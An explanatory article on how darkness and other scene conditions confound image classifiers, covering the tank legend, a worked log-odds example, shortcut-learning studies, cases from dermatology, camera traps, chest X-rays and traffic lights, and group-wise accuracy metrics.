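# Darkness and other confounding visual conditions in image classification, and how to detect them

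## What does it mean for darkness to confound an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "traffic light" or "jack-o'-lantern". Most classifiers today are neural networks. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels that people have given to a large collection of example pictures. This process can use any feature of the pictures that correlates with the labels. If most of the examples of one class are dark, the network can learn to treat darkness as evidence for that class, and it will then misjudge dark pictures of other things. Darkness is a confound in this case because it occurred together with the class in the examples but does not define it.

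### The tank story

The best-known illustration is a story about tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the essayist Gwern, collects more than twenty versions of it. In the 2008 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, US Army researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network classified all of these correctly, as well as another 100 that the researchers had held back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. In the 1992 version by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the weather is reversed. In the version that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told in 2011, someone had developed two rolls of film differently, which made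 one set of pictures a little darker, and the machine was measuring the total amount of light.

It probably never happened. Gwern found no version that could be traced to a document. The decade, the army, the kind of camera, the landscape and the telltale feature all change from one version to the next, as they do in urban legends. Jeff Kaufman had already suspected this in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), with less evidence, because the 1992 version uses the word "legend" and nobody who worked on such a project had come forward to correct the story.

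The story may be partly true. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin said he was its source. About half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a "random net" that could detect tanks in a picture of a field. Afterwards he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the net might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Fredkin does not claim that anyone ever confirmed this. Gwern guesses that the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. If so, Fredkin's suspicion was probably wrong, because their system first reduced each photograph to something like its edges, using an operation that removes absolute brightness.

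So the tank story is not evidence that networks do this. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. A standard network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. The paper traced the error to the dark backgrounds of most jack-o'-lantern pictures.

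### Classifiers, conditions and common causes

Each training picture has a label, the name of the class a person assigned it to. The network transforms the picture's pixel values layer by layer. A late layer outputs a list of numbers that represents the picture, called the embedding, and the final layer uses it to compute a score for each class. After each batch of pictures, the training algorithm computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gave the correct labels a low probability, and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss.

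A condition is a property of the whole scene or exposure that does not define the class, such as darkness, snow or a vignette around the edge of the frame. A group is all the images that share a class and a condition, such as traffic lights at night. A distribution shift is a difference between a network's training data and the data it is used on. The shift that matters for confounding is a change in how often classes and conditions occur together, as when a network whose training images show traffic lights mostly by day is used on a street at night.

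The usual test of a classifier cannot reveal the problem. Researchers test the network on pictures held out at random from their collection, but these contain the same associations as the training pictures, so a network that relies on one of those associations still passes, as the tank network did on its 100 held-out photographs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned to use location rather than shape. The paper defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data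 but fails on data from elsewhere.

In the strict sense used in causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which then correlate even though neither causes the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the word this way. For jack-o'-lanterns, the common cause is Halloween, because people light them for the occasion and photograph them in the evening. Darkness is a visible cue produced by this confounder, not the confounder itself. But the network's only input is pixels, and its errors follow the cue, so "confound" is a convenient name for the cue.

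The survey also separates correlations that arise in the sampling from those that exist in the world. The tank story is an example of the first kind. Tanks were associated with clouds only because of the photographer's schedule, and a second visit to the forest in different weather would have broken the association. The link between jack-o'-lanterns and darkness is of the second kind. Jack-o'-lanterns appear mostly after dark, so even a perfectly representative sample of photographs would contain the association. Someone who wants a network that does not use it has to collect an unrepresentative sample on purpose or intervene in some other way.

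### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has only two classes to tell apart, jack-o'-lanterns and traffic lights, and its training pictures contain equally many of each. Of the jack-o'-lanterns, 90% are dark; of the traffic lights, 10%. The classifier can also read a shape cue, which points to the right class 85% of the time, in dark pictures as often as in bright ones. (The numbers are invented.)

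A classifier makes the best possible use of two such cues by adding their log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times likelier an observation is under one class than under the other. A dark picture is nine times likelier among the jack-o'-lanterns, so darkness counts ln 9 = 2.20 in favour of "jack-o'-lantern", and brightness counts the same amount against. The shape cue counts ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 in favour of whichever class it indicates. If the classifier reads the shape of a traffic light correctly at night, shape adds 1.73 in favour of "traffic light", but darkness adds 2.20 in favour of "jack-o'-lantern". The difference is a little under 0.5 in favour of "jack-o'-lantern", a probability of 61%, so the classifier gives the wrong answer.

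Since 2.20 is larger than 1.73, this happens whenever the cues disagree. Darkness settles every case and shape affects only the confidence. The four groups then look like this:

| Group | Share of training pictures | Correct if darkness decides | Correct if shape decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack-o'-lanterns, dark | 45% | 100% | 85% |
| Jack-o'-lanterns, bright | 5% | 0% | 85% |
| Traffic lights, dark | 5% | 0% | 85% |
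| Traffic lights, bright | 45% | 100% | 85% |

Classifying by darkness is 90% accurate on the training data and on any test set from the same source, while classifying by shape alone is 85% accurate. If half the pictures in each class are dark, the darkness rule's accuracy drops to 50%, which is no better than chance. Its accuracy on pictures of traffic lights at night is 0%.

Following darkness is the optimal policy with these cues and these data, and ten times as many pictures from the same source would not change that. A better shape cue would help. If shape were right 95% of the time, its weight would be ln 19 = 2.94, enough to outweigh darkness, and the classifier would correctly identify 95% of the traffic lights at night. Darkness would still be a confounder, because when the classifier read a traffic light's shape correctly, it would assign the right answer a probability of 68% at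 night, against 99% by day.

### Too little information, or misleading information

Darkness can also cause errors when there is no confound. An underexposed photograph may not show the object's shape. This is degradation, a loss of usable information, and the pattern of errors it produces differs from those caused by confounding.

If darkness is equally common in both classes, it counts ln 1 = 0, which is no evidence either way. It can still cause mistakes by making the shape cue less reliable. If the cue is right only 60% of the time in dark pictures, the classifier errs on 40% of dark traffic lights and 40% of dark jack-o'-lanterns. It still errs on only 15% of each class in bright pictures, so darkness adds equally many mistakes in both directions. Under confounding, the classifier got every dark jack-o'-lantern right but misclassified the dark traffic lights. It also misclassified the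 bright jack-o'-lanterns, although nothing was hiding them.

The two problems also compound each other. Suppose the original association holds (90% against 10%), and shape is right 95% of the time by day and 60% at night. In bright pictures, shape has a weight of 2.94, which outweighs the 2.20 for brightness. In dark pictures, its weight is only ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so brightness prevails. The classifier then gets 95% of the daylight pictures right in both classes, but gets every traffic light at night wrong. In a test using only daylight pictures, it would appear to read shapes competently, and the confound would go undetected.

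Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, separated the two factors experimentally. They laid textures over the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, and varied how often the texture matched the class. They trained simple classifiers on seven fixed image representations, most of them from pretrained networks, and tested them on pictures whose texture pointed to a wrong class. Accuracy on these pictures was 57% when the texture had matched only at chance level during training, and 11% when it had always matched. Classifiers trained on degraded pictures in which the texture always matched reached 6%.

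Their test with the texture removed is more relevant to darkness. Classifiers trained with an uninformative texture got 66% right, while those trained with a perfectly matching texture got 36%. Those trained on degraded pictures with a perfectly matching texture got 13%, where guessing would get 10%. On this measure, poor visibility in training made the misleading cue more harmful, presumably because the classifiers had less of the object to learn from. The textures were artificial overlays, and Park and colleagues make no claim about shortcuts that occur naturally in the photographs. The percentages are also not estimates for night-time pictures.

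### Why training favours easy cues

In the worked example, the classifier relies more on darkness than on shape because darkness predicts the label better. Real networks can also come to depend on an easily learned cue even when a more predictive one is available.

The first reason is the training objective. The loss falls when the network assigns more probability to the correct labels, and it falls by the same amount whether the network relied on the object or its surroundings. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network trained to discriminate between classes can use any feature that separates them in its data. In their example, a network detects grass instead of cows, and then fails on a cow at the beach.

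Learning an easy cue early also slows the learning of others. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, each picture changes the network in proportion to the probability that the network still assigns to wrong answers. In the two-class example, that probability starts at 0.5 for every picture. Once the network has learned only darkness, it is 0.1 for the nine pictures in ten that fit the pattern and 0.9 for the remaining one, or 0.18 on average. The training signal for learning shape has therefore dropped by almost two thirds before the network has learned any shape. Geirhos and colleagues list cross-entropy among the causes of shortcuts because networks trained with it tend to stop learning once they have a simple predictor.

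What a network learns early therefore matters, and there is decent evidence about what that is. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) showed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that networks first classify pictures by simple statistics, such as the mean of each class and the covariances between pixels, and only later use more complicated ones. They found this in convolutional networks and vision transformers, the two main designs for image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10. If one class is mostly dark, its mean picture is darker at almost every pixel, so darkness is present in the first of these statistics.

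A network's early preference for simple patterns may not last. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose and colleagues (2024) tested networks on artificial data that shared only the low-order statistics of the training set. The networks did well on this data early in training but lost the ability later. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, also raises the possibility that networks are actually biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that many of these happen to be simple because of nature or the way we collect data.

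Darkness covers the whole picture, whereas many famous shortcuts, such as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, sit in one place. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*. For every pair of classes in CIFAR-10, they planted a cue in 30% of the training pictures. The local cue was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The diffuse cue was a faint mask of random noise over the entire picture, hardly visible to people, with a different mask for each class. Large networks relied on both kinds of cue. Their accuracy was very high when the cue matched the picture's class and low when it matched the other class.

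Dagaev and colleagues also trained a deliberately weak network, with one small convolutional layer and a linear output. Using only its confidence, they could tell whether a picture contained the cue in 91.5% of cases for the local cue and 90.4% for the diffuse one. Using the large network's confidence, they got 70%, the same as labelling every picture cue-free. The weak network could learn little else, but it picked up a cue spread thinly over the whole picture about as easily as a bright mark in the corner. The diffuse cue was a fixed noise pattern, which differs from low light but, like low light, isn't confined to a single region.

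In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied how networks weigh an easily extracted feature against a more reliable one. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features, varied both properties, and compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. They needed this comparison because some reliance on a correlated cue is rational, as in the worked example, and only the excess counts as bias. When the core feature was right 90% of the time, networks still relied more than the optimal classifier did on a second feature that was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times larger in scale. This bias was greater in deeper networks and small in linear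 models.

Their theoretical analysis gives a simple formula for an idealised two-layer network. For each feature, let *a* be its scale and μ the distance from each class average to the midpoint between them, divided by the spread within a class. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*μ. A feature that predicts the class with 90% accuracy has μ = 1.28, and one with 85% accuracy has μ = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less accurate feature once its scale is about a quarter larger than the other's. The formula predicts which feature the network is more sensitive to, but not by how much. The derivation uses several approximations, under which the two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, so the effect in the idealised network may be tiny.

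The experiments with pictures are more persuasive on this point. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on images that contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, even when that shape was less reliable. With photographs of birds against land or water, the network's accuracy on birds in the "wrong" surroundings fell much faster than the optimal classifier's as the background became more predictive. Its accuracy recovered when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour. Darkness can cover the whole image, so it should be a highly available cue, although these experiments did not vary the lighting.

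Availability is still hard to measure outside such laboratory data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists competing notions of a simple feature, including low spatial frequency, few parameters, and easy decoding from an untrained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure for realistic data, based on how quickly a given network would fit a given labelling.

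In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found cues of this kind in the large image collections used to train general-purpose vision models. Across about 40 million web images that still carried their camera settings, the settings varied with the subject. Photographs of birds, for instance, typically have different exposure times from photographs of kitchens. The researchers then trained networks on three subsets in which the link between subject and camera settings was weaker than normal, normal, or stronger. The stronger the link, the more the settings interfered with recognition of the subject. A camera compensates for a dim scene with a longer exposure or a higher sensitivity, so a picture may carry traces of poor light even when it does not look dark.

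These results bear on Gwern's doubt that a modern network would fail by relying on average brightness alone. He argues that preprocessing tends to even out brightness. This is true if the software standardises each picture separately, but subtracting the same constant from every picture leaves the dark ones just as dark relative to the rest. He also argues that large collections draw on so many photographers and cameras that no simple shortcut works across them. But brightness can still predict the class if the photographers all shoot the same subject in the same light. Stojnić and colleagues measured a slightly stronger association between class and image compression in the larger version of ImageNet than in the smaller one. Networks trained on the larger version were also more sensitive to traces of compression, although their training recipes differed slightly too.

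Gwern's third reason is better supported. Training usually includes randomly altered copies of each picture, some brighter or darker, which makes brightness a less dependable cue. In experiments by Stojnić and colleagues, combining random colour changes with blurring and conversion to grey greatly reduced the networks' sensitivity to camera settings and processing. A network's vulnerability to this kind of confound therefore depends a good deal on its training, and two networks with the same accuracy on ImageNet may differ widely in how they classify a traffic light at night.

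## Where have lighting and scene conditions misled classifiers?

Researchers must show two things to establish that a condition has confounded a classifier. The condition must have occurred together with a class in the training data, and the classifier must make errors when one appears without the other, even though the object is still visible. Few published cases show both. The best evidence comes from a skin cancer diagnosis dataset that researchers assembled to test for confounding. In data collected for other reasons, poor light usually comes with other changes, such as a new camera, a different place or an animal too far away to make out, so it is hard to tell which caused the errors.

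### Dark corners in photographs of skin lesions

Dermatologists photograph moles and other lesions through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. Its field of view is round, so many of the pictures have black corners. The corners have no diagnostic meaning, but in ISIC 2019 and 2020, two public collections of such pictures, they are much more common around melanomas than around benign lesions. According to Yan, Yu and colleagues, in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, a network trained on these collections tends to predict melanoma when dark corners are present. They also cite earlier work in which a network reached an AUC of 73% on pictures where the lesion was completely covered. (AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, so 50% is chance.)

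An ordinary test set would share the association, so Yan and colleagues selected 3,576 real photographs from the two collections and arranged them into five small datasets, which together they call ConfDerm. In each dataset, every training picture of one class has the same confound: dark corners or air pockets for melanomas; dark borders, rulers or hairs for benign lesions. The test pictures break the pattern. (The paper describes them in one place as random and in another as free of the confound in the affected class.)

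ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly identified only 23.48% of the test melanomas after training on the dark-corner dataset. Its accuracy over both classes was 60.86%. Since the classes are balanced, it must have classified about 98% of the benign lesions correctly, so nearly all its errors were melanomas classified as benign. The melanomas it missed were presumably those without dark corners, and dark corners lie outside the lesion anyway, so lost information cannot explain these errors.

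Yan and colleagues then corrected the network with human feedback. They grouped training pictures by appearance and by the regions the network relied on, and a person looked through the groups and named the confounds. For each confound they collected 70 pictures that showed it and 70 that did not, and did the same for 12 properties that dermatologists use in diagnosis. A linear classifier that separates the embeddings of the two sets gives a direction in embedding space, called a concept activation vector. A picture's score for that concept is how far its embedding lies along this direction. They replaced the network's final layer with one that predicts the diagnosis from the concept scores alone, and added one rule for the whole dataset, such as "do not focus on the dark corners".

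The rule is applied during training through an extra term in the loss. Let *h_d* be a picture's score for concept *d*, let *H_d* be 1 if the rule forbids that concept and 0 otherwise, and let *ŷ_c* be the output for class *c*. The term sums (*H_d* · ∂(Σ*ŷ_c*)/∂*h_d*)² over all concepts and pictures. It is large when a small change in a forbidden concept's score would change the outputs, so training pushes the network towards ignoring that concept.

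With the rule, accuracy rose to 84.95% on melanomas and 83.16% overall, which implies that accuracy on benign lesions fell from about 98% to about 81%. Concept scores without the rule did not help (59.40% overall). The same penalty gave 83.09% with a small two-layer network as the final layer, but only 47.09% with a purely linear one.

| Confound and affected class | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
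|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.86% | 83.16% |
| Hairs, benign | 64.33% | 74.91% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.13% | 75.88% |
| Rulers, benign | 77.87% | 80.38% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.58% | 62.17% |

The other confounds did less harm, or the correction removed less of it. The gain for rulers was well within the variation between runs, which was over six percentage points. With air pockets, the network classified 55.77% of the melanomas correctly and, by inference, about 65% of the benign lesions. It did poorly on both classes, so the images may simply have been difficult. Yan and colleagues also suspect that air pockets are not an important confound.

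The dark-corner result is the strongest in this field, but it comes from an extreme case. Every melanoma in the ConfDerm training set has dark corners, while in ISIC itself they are only more common in melanoma pictures. A network trained on the original collections would be more likely to learn what a melanoma looks like.

### Snow and shovels

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) searched the web for naturally occurring failures. They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, discarded those a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked clear images from the rest by hand. For example, they started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies, of which the network failed on 8,925. They reduced these to 1,452 by limiting how often any one confusion could appear, then kept 80. The resulting collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 pictures. A different network, DenseNet-121,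 classified about 2% of them correctly, while the researchers estimate human accuracy at about 90%.

After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described several backgrounds that networks seemed to treat as evidence for a class: snow for shovels, wood for nails, and leafy branches for white-headed capuchins, a kind of monkey. Of these backgrounds, only snow is a condition of the whole scene.

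Degradation probably doesn't explain the errors, because the researchers kept only pictures in which people could see the object clearly. But the evidence for confounding is anecdotal. The researchers don't say how many errors involved snow, and the collection also includes other kinds of failure, such as networks relying too heavily on colour and texture or confusing tricycles with bicycles. The 2% accuracy doesn't show how common any of these errors are, because the researchers selected the pictures for being difficult.

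### Camera traps at new sites and at night

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when they detect heat or motion. Camera traps are useful for studying lighting because each one records the same place by day and by night, and no photographer chooses when to take the picture.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and at nine new sites. The network misclassified 19.06% of the animal pictures from the familiar sites and 41.04% of those from the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference.

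A network could use the background to guess the animal, because each site had its own mix of species. But even when Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, the error at new sites (19.56%) was more than twice the error at familiar ones (8.14%). The crops still differed in lighting, camera type and some of the background, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. Using four times as many pictures from the same sites raised accuracy on crops from new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

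Beery and colleagues list poor illumination, and the motion blur that often accompanies it at night, among the difficulties of these pictures. They did not report day and night results separately, so the experiment is good evidence that networks depend on the site but weak evidence about darkness. The dependence on sites has persisted. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for British mammals, warns that such models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals". In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on biological images, was more than 90% accurate at 161 of 546 camera traps but only 50–80% accurate at another 162.

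Darkness could become a confound in camera-trap data because some species are photographed more often at night than others. *Reviving the Context* (2024) found that the mix of the ten most frequent species in the training set of iWildCam2020-WILDS, a standard camera-trap dataset, differed significantly between day and night. In an extreme case, *Animal Detection and Classification from Camera Trap Images* had only 20 daytime pictures of hares and left hares out of its daytime model. A network trained on day and night together would have learned about hares almost entirely from dark pictures. *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (2023) describes a related risk, that networks can overfit to the motion blur of flying bats.

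Such cues can also help. *Reviving the Context* gives the classifier the time of day, because an animal photographed at night is more likely to be nocturnal. The cue becomes harmful when a usually nocturnal animal, such as a hare, is out during the day, or when biologists use the classifier in a region where the animals are active at different times.

*An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020) provides indirect evidence on whether networks misuse lighting. It trained one network on daytime pictures, a second on night-time pictures and a third on both. The two specialised networks were 96% accurate overall, and the combined one 91%. Because each specialised network saw only day or only night pictures, it could not learn to associate either condition with particular classes. The combined network could, which might explain its lower accuracy. But the specialised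 networks also had less variety to deal with, which could explain the difference on its own.

There is better evidence that night pictures contain less information. Many camera traps use infrared light at night, which produces pictures without colour. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) reports that its night pictures of wolves and jackals retained little more than silhouette and relative size, which overlap considerably between the two animals. Its method groups pictures by similarity and doesn't train a classifier on their species labels, so a learned link between darkness and one of these labels is unlikely to explain any confusion between them. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* also warns that roe deer and red deer are easy to confuse at a distance and under infrared light.

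*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a model for recognising African animals was 90.1% accurate on 27,678 pictures from datasets outside its training data. Its most frequent errors were between similar-looking species, often in infrared pictures taken at night. It labelled 93 impalas as common duikers (a smaller antelope), 90 spotted hyenas as jackals, and 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins. The resemblance between the species suggests that degraded images caused the errors. But most of the listed confusions run in one direction, which could also result from a learned association or from a difference in how many pictures each species had.

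Night pictures are not always harder, though. *ShadowWolf* (2025) tested wolf detectors on 806 daytime and 334 night-time pictures. The detectors generally did better at night on F1, a score that penalises both missed wolves and false alarms. This is because the camera's infrared lamp reaches only 15 metres, so distant wolves don't show up at night. By day, the people who labelled the pictures could make out distant wolves that the detectors missed. Comparing day and night accuracy can therefore understate the effect of darkness, because darkness also removes the hardest examples from the test.

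### How an X-ray was taken

The machine, the exposure and the patient's position affect the whole of a chest X-ray, much as lighting affects a photograph. They also vary with the patient's condition. In a posteroanterior (PA) X-ray, the beam enters through the back, usually while the patient stands. In an anteroposterior (AP) X-ray, it enters through the front, and hospitals use this view mostly for patients who are too ill to stand.

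*Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* measured the resulting association in 112,104 pictures from the public dataset ChestX-ray14. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds that a picture was labelled "consolidation", meaning that fluid or other material has filled part of the lung, were more than three times as high for AP as for PA. A change from PA to AP therefore adds more than ln 3 = 1.10 to the log-odds, compared with 4.39 for the change from bright to dark in the worked example. Projection is a weaker cue than the invented darkness, but it is still useful for a network that recognises consolidation poorly. The analysis covered the labels and did not test whether any network uses the cue.

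*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks trained to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia relied on cues specific to the source of the data, even after the researchers had addressed several known confounds. They had removed large age differences between the patient groups and traces of low-resolution PDF files, and had reduced differences in positioning by cropping to the lungs. They suggest that a hospital may have used one machine only for its COVID-19 ward, so that the machine's signature revealed the diagnosis, but they did not establish that this was the cue.

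The best-known work on acquisition settings concerns race. Networks can identify a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, although radiologists cannot. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by W. Lotter which found that technical settings, such as the view position, contribute substantially to this ability. They also cite work in which a classifier predicted race from only the number of pixels at each brightness (the grey-level histogram), without any information about shape, which is close to what the network in the tank story supposedly did.

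The cue does not seem to be only a matter of brightness and contrast, because evening these out did not remove it. Sutariya and Petersen adjusted the contrast separately in small tiles of each picture. They trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and trained a further layer to predict race from its embeddings. On pictures from a different hospital system, the AUC for race was 0.624 with the adjustment and 0.623 without it. Cropping the pictures to a box around the lungs reduced the AUC for race to 0.593 and lowered the AUC for diagnosis only slightly, from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them reduced the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but lowered the AUC for diagnosis to 0.696.

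A network can encode a cue in its embeddings without relying on it for diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Ben Glocker and colleagues in which networks trained for a single disease encoded race about as strongly as an ImageNet network never trained on X-rays. They conclude that diagnostic networks use race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all. Other researchers had found that standard networks miss disease more often in Black patients, but such gaps tend to disappear after adjusting for age, sex and how common each disease is.

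Degradation seems to be a smaller problem for chest X-rays. *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* altered chest X-rays to look as if they had been taken with half or a quarter of the radiation. Within each view position, the networks' predictions changed by at most 0.015 on average, though a few of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant.

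### Dark traffic lights

Traffic lights at night were the original example of darkness as a confound, but in the most detailed study of how a traffic-light detector fails, the dark lights were mostly just hard to see. For that study, *VATLD*, Gou, Zou and colleagues (2020) worked with engineers who test perception software for self-driving cars. They used a detector with a standard design, which both finds and classifies the lights in a street scene. They trained it on 5,093 pictures and tested it on 8,334.

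To find a traffic light detector's weak points, researchers trained a second network to compress each cropped traffic light into 32 numbers and rebuild the picture from them. Some of the numbers corresponded to recognisable properties, such as colour or brightness. An algorithm then changed the numbers in small steps, pasted the rebuilt light back into its scene, and stopped when the detector no longer found it. A smaller change meant that the detector was less robust for that light. The algorithm made the detector miss 6,830 of 7,286 lights.

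Robustness was particularly low for dark lights of ambiguous colour. The engineers looked at the original scenes and found that these lights were far away, partly hidden, or in the shadow of buildings and trees. This is a case of degradation rather than rarity, because the training data contained plenty of similar lights.

Rarity did explain why the detector was also unsure about very bright red lights, which were less common in training than in the test pictures. Gou and colleagues added 940 artificial examples of bright red and yellow lights to the training data. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed lights and false alarms, rose from 0.599 to 0.643 for red lights. Extra examples of dark, ambiguous lights helped less. A detector trained with artificially altered lights of all kinds scored 0.504 on real pictures, and one trained with additional dark ones scored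 0.518, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

The analysis describes the appearance of the light itself, and Gou and colleagues leave the surrounding scene to future work. It therefore could not have revealed an error like the jack-o'-lantern one, which came from the background.

### The cases by strength of evidence

| Case | Condition | What the evidence supports | Strength |
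|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (Yan and colleagues) | Dark corners | Confounding: accuracy on melanomas rose from 23% to 85% with a rule against using the corners | Strong, but in data selected to contain the confound |
| Camera traps at new sites (Beery and colleagues) | Background, lighting and camera together | Dependence on the site: error rose from 19% to 41% | Strong for the site, weak for lighting |
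| COVID-19 X-rays (*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*) | Source of the data | Confounding by an unidentified cue | Moderate |
| Animals under infrared light (*Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*; *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*) | Darkness, loss of colour | Mainly degradation: similar species become hard to separate | Moderate |
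| Traffic lights (Gou and colleagues) | Dark, ambiguous lights | Degradation through distance, shadow and obstruction | Moderate |
| Day and night networks (*An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection*) | Darkness | Possibly confounding: 91% for one combined network, 96% for two separate ones | Weak |
| ImageNet-A (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Snow | Confounding, from inspection of individual pictures | Weak |
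| X-ray projection (*Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*) | Direction of the beam | An association in the labels that a network could use | Strong for the association, none for its use |

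## How is the harm from a lighting shift measured?

The simplest approach is to compare a classifier's accuracy on dark pictures with its accuracy on bright ones. Image degradation alone can lower accuracy, so a drop does not show that darkness is a confound.

The comparison can also miss a severe confound. In the worked example with jack-o'-lanterns and traffic lights, if all four groups are the same size, the classifier that predicts from darkness is 50% accurate both in the dark and by day, so its accuracy doesn't drop.

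### Crossing class with lighting

For a better test, researchers group the test pictures by both class and lighting, then assemble test sets that differ only in how often each class appears under each lighting condition. A matched set has the same association between class and lighting as the training data, a balanced set has none, and a reversed set has the opposite one. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) proposes a training method for test data in which the association is reduced or reversed.

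The table gives results on the three sets for three hypothetical classifiers. The first classifies images by darkness. The second classifies them by shape, which it identifies correctly 85% of the time. The third also uses shape, but identifies it correctly only 60% of the time in the dark.

| Test set | Jack-o'-lanterns that are dark | Traffic lights that are dark | Follows darkness | Follows shape | Follows shape, reads it poorly in the dark |
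|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 90% | 10% | 90% | 85% | 72.5% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% | 85% | 72.5% |
| Reversed | 10% | 90% | 10% | 85% | 72.5% |

Half the pictures in every set are dark, so poor visibility causes the third classifier to make the same number of errors on each set. Only the classifier that uses darkness as evidence gets worse as the association weakens.

It matters that one of the sets reverses the association between darkness and the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates this with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. Standard methods remained accurate on the collections where the correlation was +90% or +80%, but did poorly where it was −90%. Adding another collection with a positive correlation left a wide gap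 between the worst and median accuracy, while adding one with a correlation of −80% closed much of it. A test set in which darkness predicts the label only slightly less well than before may therefore reveal very little.

Real degradation is less tidy than in the table, because darkness can hide one class more than another. Traffic lights are still visible at night when most animals are not. If a classifier tends to give the same answer whenever an image shows little detail, its accuracy will change from one test set to the next even though it never learned a link between darkness and that answer. Researchers can check for this by training a second network on data in which darkness is equally common in every class. If the second network makes the same lopsided errors, the association in the first network's training data did not cause them.

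### Average, balanced and worst-group accuracy

Let *a*(*y*, *c*) be the accuracy on pictures of class *y* under condition *c*, let *w*(*y*, *c*) be the fraction of test pictures in that group, and let *G* be the number of groups. Then:

- average accuracy = Σ *w*(*y*, *c*) · *a*(*y*, *c*)
- balanced accuracy = (1/*G*) · Σ *a*(*y*, *c*)
- worst-group accuracy = min *a*(*y*, *c*)

The sums and the minimum run over all groups. Other work often uses "balanced accuracy" to mean an average over classes, ignoring conditions. On the matched test set, the classifier that classifies by darkness has an average accuracy of 90%, a balanced accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

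Only the first formula depends on the mix of pictures in the test. Once researchers know the accuracy on each group, they can calculate the average accuracy for any other mix, as long as the pictures within each group look the same as before.

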